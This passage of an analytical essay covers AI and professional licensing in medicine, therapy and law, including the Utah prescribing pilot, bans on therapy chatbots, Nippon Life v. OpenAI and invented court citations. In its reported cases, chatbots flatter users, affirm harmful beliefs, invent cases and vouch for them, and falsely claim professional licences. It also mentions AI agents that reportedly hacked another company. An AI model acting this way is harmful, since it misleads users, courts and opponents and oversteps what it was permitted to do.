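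By October the AMA was also describing conditions under which AI could take on more work. Its new framework would authorise an AI system to perform a particular function, without making it a practitioner, only if evidence supported doing so (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Later that month the AMA set out how the parties involved should share responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

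Utah's approach is closer to authorising functions one at a time than the earlier dispute suggests. Its agreements cover one product and one set of tasks, and in principle the product must perform well before supervision loosens. The remaining disagreements are about how strong the evidence has to be and who judges it. Authorising functions one at a time would also suit doctors, because a physician would still be responsible for the patient as a whole.

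The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. That would settle Gerke's question about whether a prescriber has to be human. In October the AMA called for the FDA to base its oversight of generative AI on the level of risk.

### Where each side made its case

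Abbott expected newcomers to establish themselves in the workplace before turning to the law. Doctronic roughly fits this pattern, since it had millions of conversations with the public before it asked for legal permission. But it didn't have to win over Utah's legislature, which had already given an office the power to waive rules. The Cicero Institute, by contrast, has worked mainly through the law.

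The Medical Licensing Board argued inside the state administration, where it had no veto. The AMA used both the law and public opinion. In a *Salt Lake Tribune* piece about Utah's pilot, its chief executive, John Whyte, argued that patients and doctors need to be able to trust such systems (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The state also appealed to the public. In January it announced Doctronic as the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills" and quoted a senator who praised the principle of "doctor, not device". In its later FAQ, the state stresses that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription.

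Practising doctors are less united than their professional organisations. Doctors review and sign the AI's renewals, and two large health systems have joined the programme. By approving renewals in the first phase, doctors are also producing evidence that could make their approval unnecessary. Pharmacists will have more say in the second phase, when they will see each renewal before any doctor does. Doctronic will then have to report how often pharmacists send one back.

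## Therapy chatbots and the states that ban them

While Utah was setting aside its medical licensing rules, other states were passing laws to keep AI out of psychotherapy, the treatment of mental illness through conversation. In the United States, psychologists, clinical social workers, counsellors and family therapists need a state licence to practise it. Physical procedures keep doctors involved in care, but therapists mostly talk, and a chatbot can do that at any hour for little or no money.

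States have protected therapists' jurisdiction in two main ways. Some reserve the work of therapy for licence holders, and others reserve only the title.

### Reserving the work

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, is the model for most of these laws. It forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company can't sell an "AI therapist" there even if its advertisements disclose that the therapist is a program.

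Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Helms (2025) summarises both categories for California's licensing board in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*. Administrative support includes scheduling, reminders, billing and insurance claims. Supplementary support covers keeping records, writing therapy notes and using data to track a client's progress. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing and get consent.

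Under the Act, therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states", according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from a company that makes an app. A therapist could use software to chart a client's weekly questionnaire scores, for example, but not to judge from the client's voice whether she was more depressed than last week. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and the Act gives clients no right to sue.

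In Abbott's terms, therapists kept diagnosis, inference and treatment and handed the paperwork to AI, much as English oncologists gave up drawing outlines. Many clinicians had already done this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) cites a survey in which over a quarter of responding members of the American Psychiatric Association used AI for clinical notes.

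By November 2026 Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Rhode Island copied Illinois almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. But "ban" describes some of the seven better than others. Moen sets out the terms in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee, and in Utah, which permits therapy chatbots and regulates them:

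| State | What a company may not do | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | Present its AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to give mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Tennessee | Advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Sell users' health information, or aim advertisements at them based on what they type | Up to $2,500 |

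Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's and is stricter with therapists, who may use AI only for administrative tasks and must check its work. Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising, so in effect it reserves only the professional title. Utah requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human before the first conversation, when the user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks.

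### Reserving the title

California's AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on professional titles to AI. Neither a chatbot nor its advertising may use words or letters implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses most of the state's therapists, explains in its *Bill Analysis* (2026) that each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation and that the relevant licensing board can seek a court order. A chatbot that called itself a psychologist in a thousand conversations could therefore commit a thousand violations.

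The American Psychological Association had argued for this approach in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024. It reasoned that licensing exists to protect consumers, so the rule that stops an unqualified person from using the title "psychologist" should apply to chatbots too.

Pennsylvania's Department of State set up a task force in February 2026 to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. In May the state sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. The state's case relies heavily on a character that gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, then found that characters on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave false licence numbers when asked.

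On some of these sites, White had to write the description that produced a doctor, so a company could argue that the user was writing fiction and nobody was deceived. That defence is fair when the user invented the doctor, but much weaker when the site offers a ready-made one to a stranger who describes real symptoms and is unlikely to look up the number.

### The ban that California's governor vetoed

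In January 2026 the California senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903, a bill resembling the Illinois Act. The state's associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health organisations sponsored it, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. It passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

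California's hospital and medical associations had opposed SB 903 unless legislators amended it. They argued that its ban on psychotherapy by AI was redundant because existing licensing law already prohibited it. They were more worried about triage and screening. If a clinic used software to sort new patients' questionnaire answers by urgency, for example, a licensed professional would have had to approve the result. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom also objected to requiring approval for routine screening and invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

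The part of the bill that sank it concerned who decides how soon a clinic sees a patient, and had little to do with chatbots that pose as therapists. Therapists' groups wanted their members to keep making that decision, while hospitals and doctors' groups, whose members employ or refer to therapists, wanted to use software for it. Abbott would have recognised this as an ordinary workplace contest that had reached the legislature.

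Newsom did sign AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licence holders and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. California therefore reserved the work in general terms, without SB 903's list of forbidden uses.

### Whether therapy chatbots help people

The case for therapy chatbots began with Woebot, which launched in 2017 and answered users with scripts its makers had written. In an early trial with 70 college students, those who used it had significantly less depression after two weeks than those who got an e-book. According to the committee's analysis, which cites a web article for the figure, such chatbots provide about half the benefit of conventional therapy. The analysis adds that they mostly help people with mild or moderate problems.

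Therabot, from Dartmouth College, uses a language model to respond to whatever the user types. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published its first randomised trial in 2025, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Heinz and colleagues reported effects of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms, which are large for any psychological treatment.

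A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because people on it know they are getting no treatment. The trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or how much of the gain came from having something attentive to talk to. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That was 28 interventions for 106 users in a few weeks, and a commercial chatbot with a million users would need an enormous staff to provide the same supervision.

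Participants also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. This is some evidence against the claim in Padilla's fact sheet for SB 903 that AI can't replace the connection with a human therapist. But people also rated GPT-5.5 highly in Maier's charity experiment, where it mostly affirmed what they already planned to do. Agreement can be harmful in therapy, since a depressed person's plans may be part of the illness.

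### Harms and waiting lists

The best-known allegations of harm come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, and his mother alleges that one of its chatbots claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that a fictional psychologist on the same site encouraged his resentment of them. A third suit alleges that over several months before 16-year-old Adam Raine died, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

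These are allegations, and a handful of terrible cases can't show how often chatbots do harm. But in a survey the committee cites, over 90% of the psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would cause harms such as deepening social withdrawal or worsening delusions in people in crisis. These clinicians have a professional stake in the question, but they also have direct experience with patients.

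One argument against the bans is the shortage of therapists. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to Senator Padilla's office, which was promoting the ban. Almost half of American adults with mental health needs report obstacles to care, such as cost, stigma or a lack of providers. The technology trade group TechNet argued that requiring a clinician's approval would create a bottleneck (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

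For someone who can't get a therapist, a waiting list is the right comparison for Therabot. The results suggest that a carefully supervised chatbot is much better than nothing for at least a few weeks.

In a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, which the committee cites, nearly half of respondents with mental health problems had used a general chatbot for psychological support, and most found it helpful. The survey does not estimate use across the whole population. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be over a million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

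### Chatbots that never claim to be therapists

Neither kind of law was written with these users in mind. AB 489 and Tennessee's law are title laws, which depend on what a chatbot or its advertising claims. ChatGPT can spend an hour helping someone through a panic attack without claiming a licence, so a title law doesn't cover it. A title law would fit the two lawsuits about fictional therapists but not the one about ChatGPT.

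Nevada's law reaches further, but it doesn't cover a general chatbot, which isn't "specifically programmed" to give mental health care. The Illinois Act might, since it covers anyone who provides therapy by any means. A company would reply that it offers a general assistant and that its users choose what to discuss. The California bill showed how hard it is to write a definition that settles this. Its April version counted "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress as psychotherapeutic communication. That alone would cover a friend comforting someone by telephone, so the bill limited the definition to clinical or professional settings, which again excludes general chatbots.

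Enforcement would also be awkward because, as the Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out, if a chatbot gave restricted care without naming a profession, nobody could tell whether the case belonged to the medical, psychology, nursing or behavioral sciences board. The complaints about AI that the Board described from the previous year all concerned its own licensees: one therapist had used AI for notes after the client refused consent, another had pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third had used AI to guide a session.

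A different group of laws regulates how chatbots behave, whatever they are called. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes rules on disclosing that the user is talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to users in crisis. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. These laws are the most relevant to the Raine case because they cover what a chatbot does when someone mentions suicide. But most apply only to certain kinds of chatbot, and *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted.

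### Protecting patients or protecting therapists

Supporters of the Illinois Act were open about also wanting to protect jobs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) quotes a statement of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The state's chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill. In California, the sponsors were mostly therapists' organisations and a union.

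A sponsor with an interest in a law can still be right about it. Therapy is a credence good, meaning that clients struggle to judge its quality even after receiving it, and people in crisis are especially badly placed to do so. The laws also restrict therapists, who lose some time-saving uses of AI. Therapists are unlikely to lose many clients to chatbots soon because so many people are waiting for appointments. In the longer run, though, they are in the same position as the anaesthesiologists who faced Sedasys, because nobody pays a therapist when a client talks to Therabot.

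The argument that the bans protect patients is weakest on general chatbots, which the bans leave alone although far more people use them. The bans remove products designed and sold as therapy, some of which might have clinicians overseeing them. SB 903's sponsors listed Therabot with products such as TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist" as things the public needed protection from. The Illinois Act treats a chatbot that has been through a randomised trial the same as one that hasn't, although the difference matters a great deal to patients.

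A law meant mainly to protect patients would give companies some way to show that a chatbot should be allowed. As amended in June, SB 903 did so by allowing AI to talk to patients therapeutically if the FDA had approved it for that use. Illinois's Act has no such exception. Even with one, few companies might qualify. Woebot closed its app, which had served about 1.5 million people, in 2025, partly because of difficulties with FDA authorisation and partly because of competition from ChatGPT, which had never applied for FDA authorisation.

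## Legal advice from people and programs without a licence

Illinois has long had a law against practising as a lawyer without a licence. In March 2026 an insurance company asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that OpenAI had broken that law through ChatGPT.

American states let people represent themselves in court (appear pro se) and let anyone explain the law in general terms, in a book or on a website. But only lawyers may advise someone else on their case or draft the court papers for it. For example, debt collectors in New York generally have three years to sue over an unpaid credit card bill. A leaflet may explain this and tell anyone sued later to tick "statute of limitations" on the court's answer form. But a neighbour who reads your bank statements, works out that you last paid four years ago and tells you to tick the box is giving legal advice. In Abbott's terms, lawyers control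 diagnosis and inference in particular cases but not the abstract knowledge.

Chatbots make it hard to separate legal information from legal advice. A chatbot has learned the general information found in a legal leaflet, but a user can also paste in bank statements and ask which box to tick on a form. The answer could count as information, since the program only combines published law with facts the user already had, but much of a lawyer's work in a simple case is the same.

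Lawyers did not always have this protection. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief because a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed it. The court reasoned that the licensing rule protected the litigant from the agent's ignorance. Corporations later became lawyers' main competitors, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services.

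### The settlement that ChatGPT helped to reopen

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer began paying her benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

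The rest of the story comes mainly from the insurer's complaint. According to Nippon Life (2026), Dela Torre told her lawyer a year later that she wanted to reopen the case, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms too late.

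The judge refused Dela Torre's request in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to the insurer, Nippon Life, she also filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts as established. One filing cited a case that doesn't exist. Nippon Life says that ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of these filings, and that responding to them cost it about $300,000.

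It wants that money back from OpenAI, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring the company from practising law in Illinois. It makes three claims.

Nippon Life's claim of interference with a contract requires that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew because she described the settlement to ChatGPT, and that the company designs the chatbot to keep people engaged. But the complaint identifies nobody at OpenAI who read her conversations, and wanting users to keep chatting is very different from wanting them to breach a particular contract.

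The abuse-of-process claim is that Dela Torre used the courts for an improper purpose, in this case revenge, and that OpenAI helped her. Nippon Life argues that someone with no legal training and injured hands could not have filed so much alone. That is plausible, but ChatGPT's usefulness to her is little evidence that OpenAI shared her purpose.

The claim of unlicensed practice looks stronger, because it depends mostly on the kind of work done. In 1933 the Illinois Supreme Court defined practising law to include preparing court papers and "in general, all advice to clients, and all action taken for them". Kalish thinks the violation would be clear if a friend of Dela Torre's had done what ChatGPT did. But Nippon Life weakened its claim by suing under the older law, written for unlicensed individuals, and leaving out the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the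 obvious fit.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal expertise to apply. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

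OpenAI also called ChatGPT a helpful research aid that improves access to the courts. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency for praising the chatbot's legal help while describing it as a mere predictor of words. Both claims can be true, since a law textbook also helps people without knowing anything, though a textbook can't read a letter from your lawyer and tell you that he is manipulating you. OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT uses any legal skill is harder to believe, given that the chatbot passed the bar exam, according to Nippon Life's complaint.

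Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product and is responsible for it. It also cited an OpenAI report on an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked into another company. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is in tension with OpenAI calling its models word predictors. But the agents' persistence in that incident is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to break the settlement in this case. The case was still pending in October 2026.

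### Who enforces the lawyers' claim

Illinois's licensing rule was originally meant to protect clients, but here the client's opponent, Nippon Life, is using it. Dela Torre, the client, isn't complaining about ChatGPT, and in one filing she called it a tool designed for people like her. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over its legal bills, and if OpenAI paid them, the insurer would have little reason to keep fighting over who may give legal advice.

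Other private parties have tried to enforce licensing rules. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death, alleging that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it. Professions care most about losing business to unlicensed rivals, but a firm has trouble proving that any particular client would otherwise have hired it.

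In January 2023, DoNotPay's founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have the company's software coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but he dropped the idea after several state bars threatened action. The company kept selling its other services, such as generating demand letters and court documents.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had no lawyers checking the quality of its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers, and to stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional. The FTC did not argue that selling legal help without a licence was wrong. A company with good test results could make the same claims and satisfy the order, though a state bar might still file a complaint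 against it.

Bar associations may be cautious about acting against chatbot companies because of a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on teeth whitening. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, had ordered unlicensed people to stop offering the service. The Court ruled that such a board could be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervised it. A board of lawyers that ordered a chatbot company out of the market would invite the same challenge. Many lawyers also use chatbots at work, so they have another reason not to oppose them. Neither reason prevents a bar from acting, and this explanation is partly a guess.

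### Volunteers with a script

New York's rule also applies to people who try to be careful. Upsolve, a nonprofit whose app helps people file for bankruptcy, wanted to train volunteers to help people sued by debt collectors. The volunteers would explain the terms on the court's standard answer form, follow a training guide on which defences to raise, and make clear that they weren't lawyers. One of them was to be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the Bronx.

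Upsolve sued in January 2022 to stop the state from enforcing the rule against its volunteers, arguing that the First Amendment protected their advice as speech. A judge agreed that May and let the programme run. In September 2025 the Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for New York, accepted that the licensing rules restrict speech but held that they do so whatever the speaker's message. The state therefore had to meet only a moderate standard of justification, rather than the very strict one the first judge had applied.

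Judge Lewis Kaplan applied the easier standard and dismissed the case on 6 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including when to raise each defence, but its volunteers could not tell a particular person which defence fits their case. Kaplan reasoned that people are most likely to rely on bad advice, and suffer from it, when it concerns a lawsuit they are facing. The exemption he noted would be hard to meet for a pastor who wants to help people tick boxes, because it requires two semesters of law school and joining an approved programme run by lawyers.

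Upsolve's lawyers objected that this ruling leaves no room for evidence. Kaplan did hold that the quality of Upsolve's advice didn't matter, since the state may make one rule for everybody who might want to give such advice. Some of those people are dishonest, and courts can't easily write an exception for the good ones. This may be why a coalition of legal aid organisations and consumer law experts supported the state, as Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports. They work with poor clients and presumably had no interest in protecting lawyers' fees. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice supported Upsolve.

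In the Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), one of Upsolve's lawyers says that New Yorkers already get this advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots", and that Upsolve only wanted it to come from people with training. Upsolve promised to appeal. Later that month, the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had upheld Colorado's ban on licensed counsellors offering "conversion therapy" to minors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up* (2026). That decision probably helps Upsolve less than it might seem to, because Colorado banned one kind of counselling, while New York requires a licence for all legal advice.

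### An AI law firm in England

In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking in court, and leaves ordinary legal advice open to anyone. So an English company can sell a chatbot that answers questions about a tenancy, provided it doesn't call the chatbot a solicitor, but it needs authorisation if the chatbot will run court cases.

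In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors' firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield, founded by the litigation lawyer Philip Young and the physicist Daniel Long, helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software can send a polite reminder for £2, then a formal demand, and then prepare the claim for the small claims court.

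The regulator checked how Garfield would protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and catch errors. The software may not propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other. Young planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. Utah loosened its supervision of Doctronic in roughly the same way, at least on paper.

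A client whom Garfield harms can therefore complain to somebody who is insured, while Dela Torre has only OpenAI's terms of use. But Garfield's task is also much easier than hers was, because an unpaid invoice usually raises the same few questions and the small claims court expects people to come without a lawyer. Because the regulator approved a system for a narrow job, its approval is little guide to whether an AI law firm could handle a contested disability claim.

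Garfield helps small businesses collect unpaid invoices, while Upsolve's volunteers helped people accused of owing money, mostly by professional debt collectors. Automating claims without automating defences could worsen the imbalance in debt courts, although the two services involve different kinds of creditor.

### States that loosen the rules

American states regulate lawyers mainly through their supreme courts, so loosening the rules usually means persuading judges, who are lawyers themselves. Some courts have agreed. Alaska's supreme court decided in 2022 to let a legal aid organisation train and supervise non-lawyers who give advice, and South Carolina's approved a similar pilot in 2024 for NAACP volunteers who help tenants facing eviction. Upsolve had asked for similar permission in New York.

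Other reforms concern who can own law firms. Utah's supreme court opened a sandbox for new kinds of legal business in 2020. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and in 2025 it licensed one belonging to KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. In Arizona, then, the accountants have won part of what they sought in the campaign that collapsed after Enron. The same rule lets a software company own a law firm whose lawyers take responsibility for the AI's work, much as Garfield's lawyers do.

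Reforms can also be reversed. Washington State created a licence in 2012 for technicians who could advise on family law without a law degree. Its supreme court voted in 2020 to stop issuing new licences, citing the programme's cost and the small number of people who had taken it up.

### The New York chatbot bill

New York's legislators considered going the other way. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill in April 2025 covering law, medicine and a long list of other licensed professions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) became a very different measure when the Senate amended the text in May 2026:

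| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What an operator may not allow | "Any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or invented professional |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The state's attorney general |
| Cost of a violation | The victim's losses, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
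| If the user deliberately got round the safeguards | No exception | The operator isn't liable |

Under both versions, telling users that they are talking to a machine is no defence.

Under the original New York bill, no company could have been sure which of its chatbot's answers a court would call "substantive", so the distinction between information and advice would have disappeared in practice. In *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, predicted that companies would switch off anything close to legal help, which would benefit lawyers and do the most harm to people without one. Roberts also argued that the bill exempted the makers of models such as ChatGPT. This is only partly right, because the exemption covers developers who license their technology to others, and OpenAI runs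 ChatGPT itself.

Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* noted that private lawsuits would have replaced regulators as the gatekeepers. Nippon Life's case gives some idea of how this would work. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee backed the original bill in January 2026, with reservations. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) pointed out that the bill also covered interior design and land surveying, and asked for a profession-by-profession approach, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

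The amended bill is close to the title laws that some states apply to therapy chatbots. It would cover a chatbot that invents a bar number, but probably not what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre, unless a court decided that drafting a motion amounts to impersonating a lawyer. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent the bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and it was still there in July. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a milder bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers, partly because it might violate free speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

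### Bad advice or none

Dela Torre's case is a good argument for the licensing rules. Clients have trouble judging legal advice even after they receive it, and she preferred the wrong adviser to the right one. Her lawyer told her an unwelcome truth that the judge later confirmed. ChatGPT allegedly told her what she wanted to hear, as GPT-5.5 mostly did in Maier's charity experiment. A lawyer who had filed those papers would have risked fines and the loss of their licence, which is a strong reason to tell a client no. The bad advice also burdened the opponent and the court, and neither had agreed to the risk.

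But most people with a legal problem aren't choosing between a lawyer and a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got too little help or none with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. *Millions of Americans continue to lack meaningful access to justice* (Highfill, 2026), a column in the American Bar Association's magazine, attributes this to cost. Many defendants in debt cases never respond, and the court then rules for the collector without considering whether the debt is valid or too old. For them, it makes sense to compare a chatbot's advice with no advice, just as it made sense to compare Therabot with a waiting list for users who couldn't find a therapist.

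Many people without lawyers already use AI on their court filings. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of their filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The software makes mistakes, and some of these people may only have wanted help with their grammar. The figure also doesn't separate tenants with a good defence from people relitigating settled claims.

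The two arguments apply to different situations. Mediocre advice can do little harm to a person who is about to lose by default, and the answer form limits how much trouble it can cause anyone else. A person with a signed settlement can lose a lot, and open-ended drafting lets them run up an opponent's legal costs for a year. On this reasoning, states should first allow unlicensed help with short, standard tasks for people who would otherwise do nothing. New York has defended in court a rule that bars trained volunteers from one of those tasks, while its residents can ask ChatGPT for the same advice, and for much riskier help, at any time.

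## Invented citations and risk scores in court

One of Dela Torre's filings cited a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers have submitted hundreds of filings with the same fault, although they know how to look up a case and can lose their licences for misleading a court. Judges belong to the same profession, yet some have had statistical predictions about defendants for more than twenty years and have often set them aside.

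### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because the treaty on international flights gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that period. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". ChatGPT gave him summaries with judges' names and quotations, but it had made up at least six of the decisions.

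Judge Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz had searched for one of these decisions, failed to find it, and kept silent about that. Schwartz testified that he had supposed it was unpublished or hard to get and "just never thought it could be made up." He wasn't admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

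Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One supposed appeals court opinion began with a claim over one man's death, then switched to a different man who had been denied boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

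The lawyers admitted the truth in late May. Judge Castel fined them and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named on the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had come forward in March or April, so he was punishing the cover-up at least as much as the research.

### Counting the cases

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of cases in which a court found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on invented material. The database therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed. It held 2,334 cases from around the world on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

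Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, breaks down the American cases up to 27 July. There were 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, and then the numbers jumped:

| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| By lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| By judges | 4 | 4 |
| With a monetary penalty | 97 | 58 |
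| With a referral to a disciplinary body | 59 | 21 |

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the cases. Nobody knows how many of their filings, or of lawyers' filings, involved AI, so this figure doesn't show that lawyers are more careful.

The count has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models. The latest figures may rise, since he adds older cases as people report them, but they would have to rise a lot to reverse the trend. He also thinks there aren't that many cases overall. Federal district courts alone receive around 300,000 new civil cases a year.

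Gubailovsky's Russian report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never invent references. But three weaknesses have grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer looking for a precedent may therefore get a real case with an overly favorable reading of it, which is harder to detect than an invented one.

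### What it costs to file a fake

Most American fines for invented citations fall between $1,000 and $5,000. In 2025 courts imposed ten penalties under $100 and four above $50,000. Judges tend to be gentler with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that when Oscar Brownfield, an Oklahoma school employee, cited fictitious cases in a motion against his employer's lawyers, the lawyers asked for $7,000 and the judge fined him $500.

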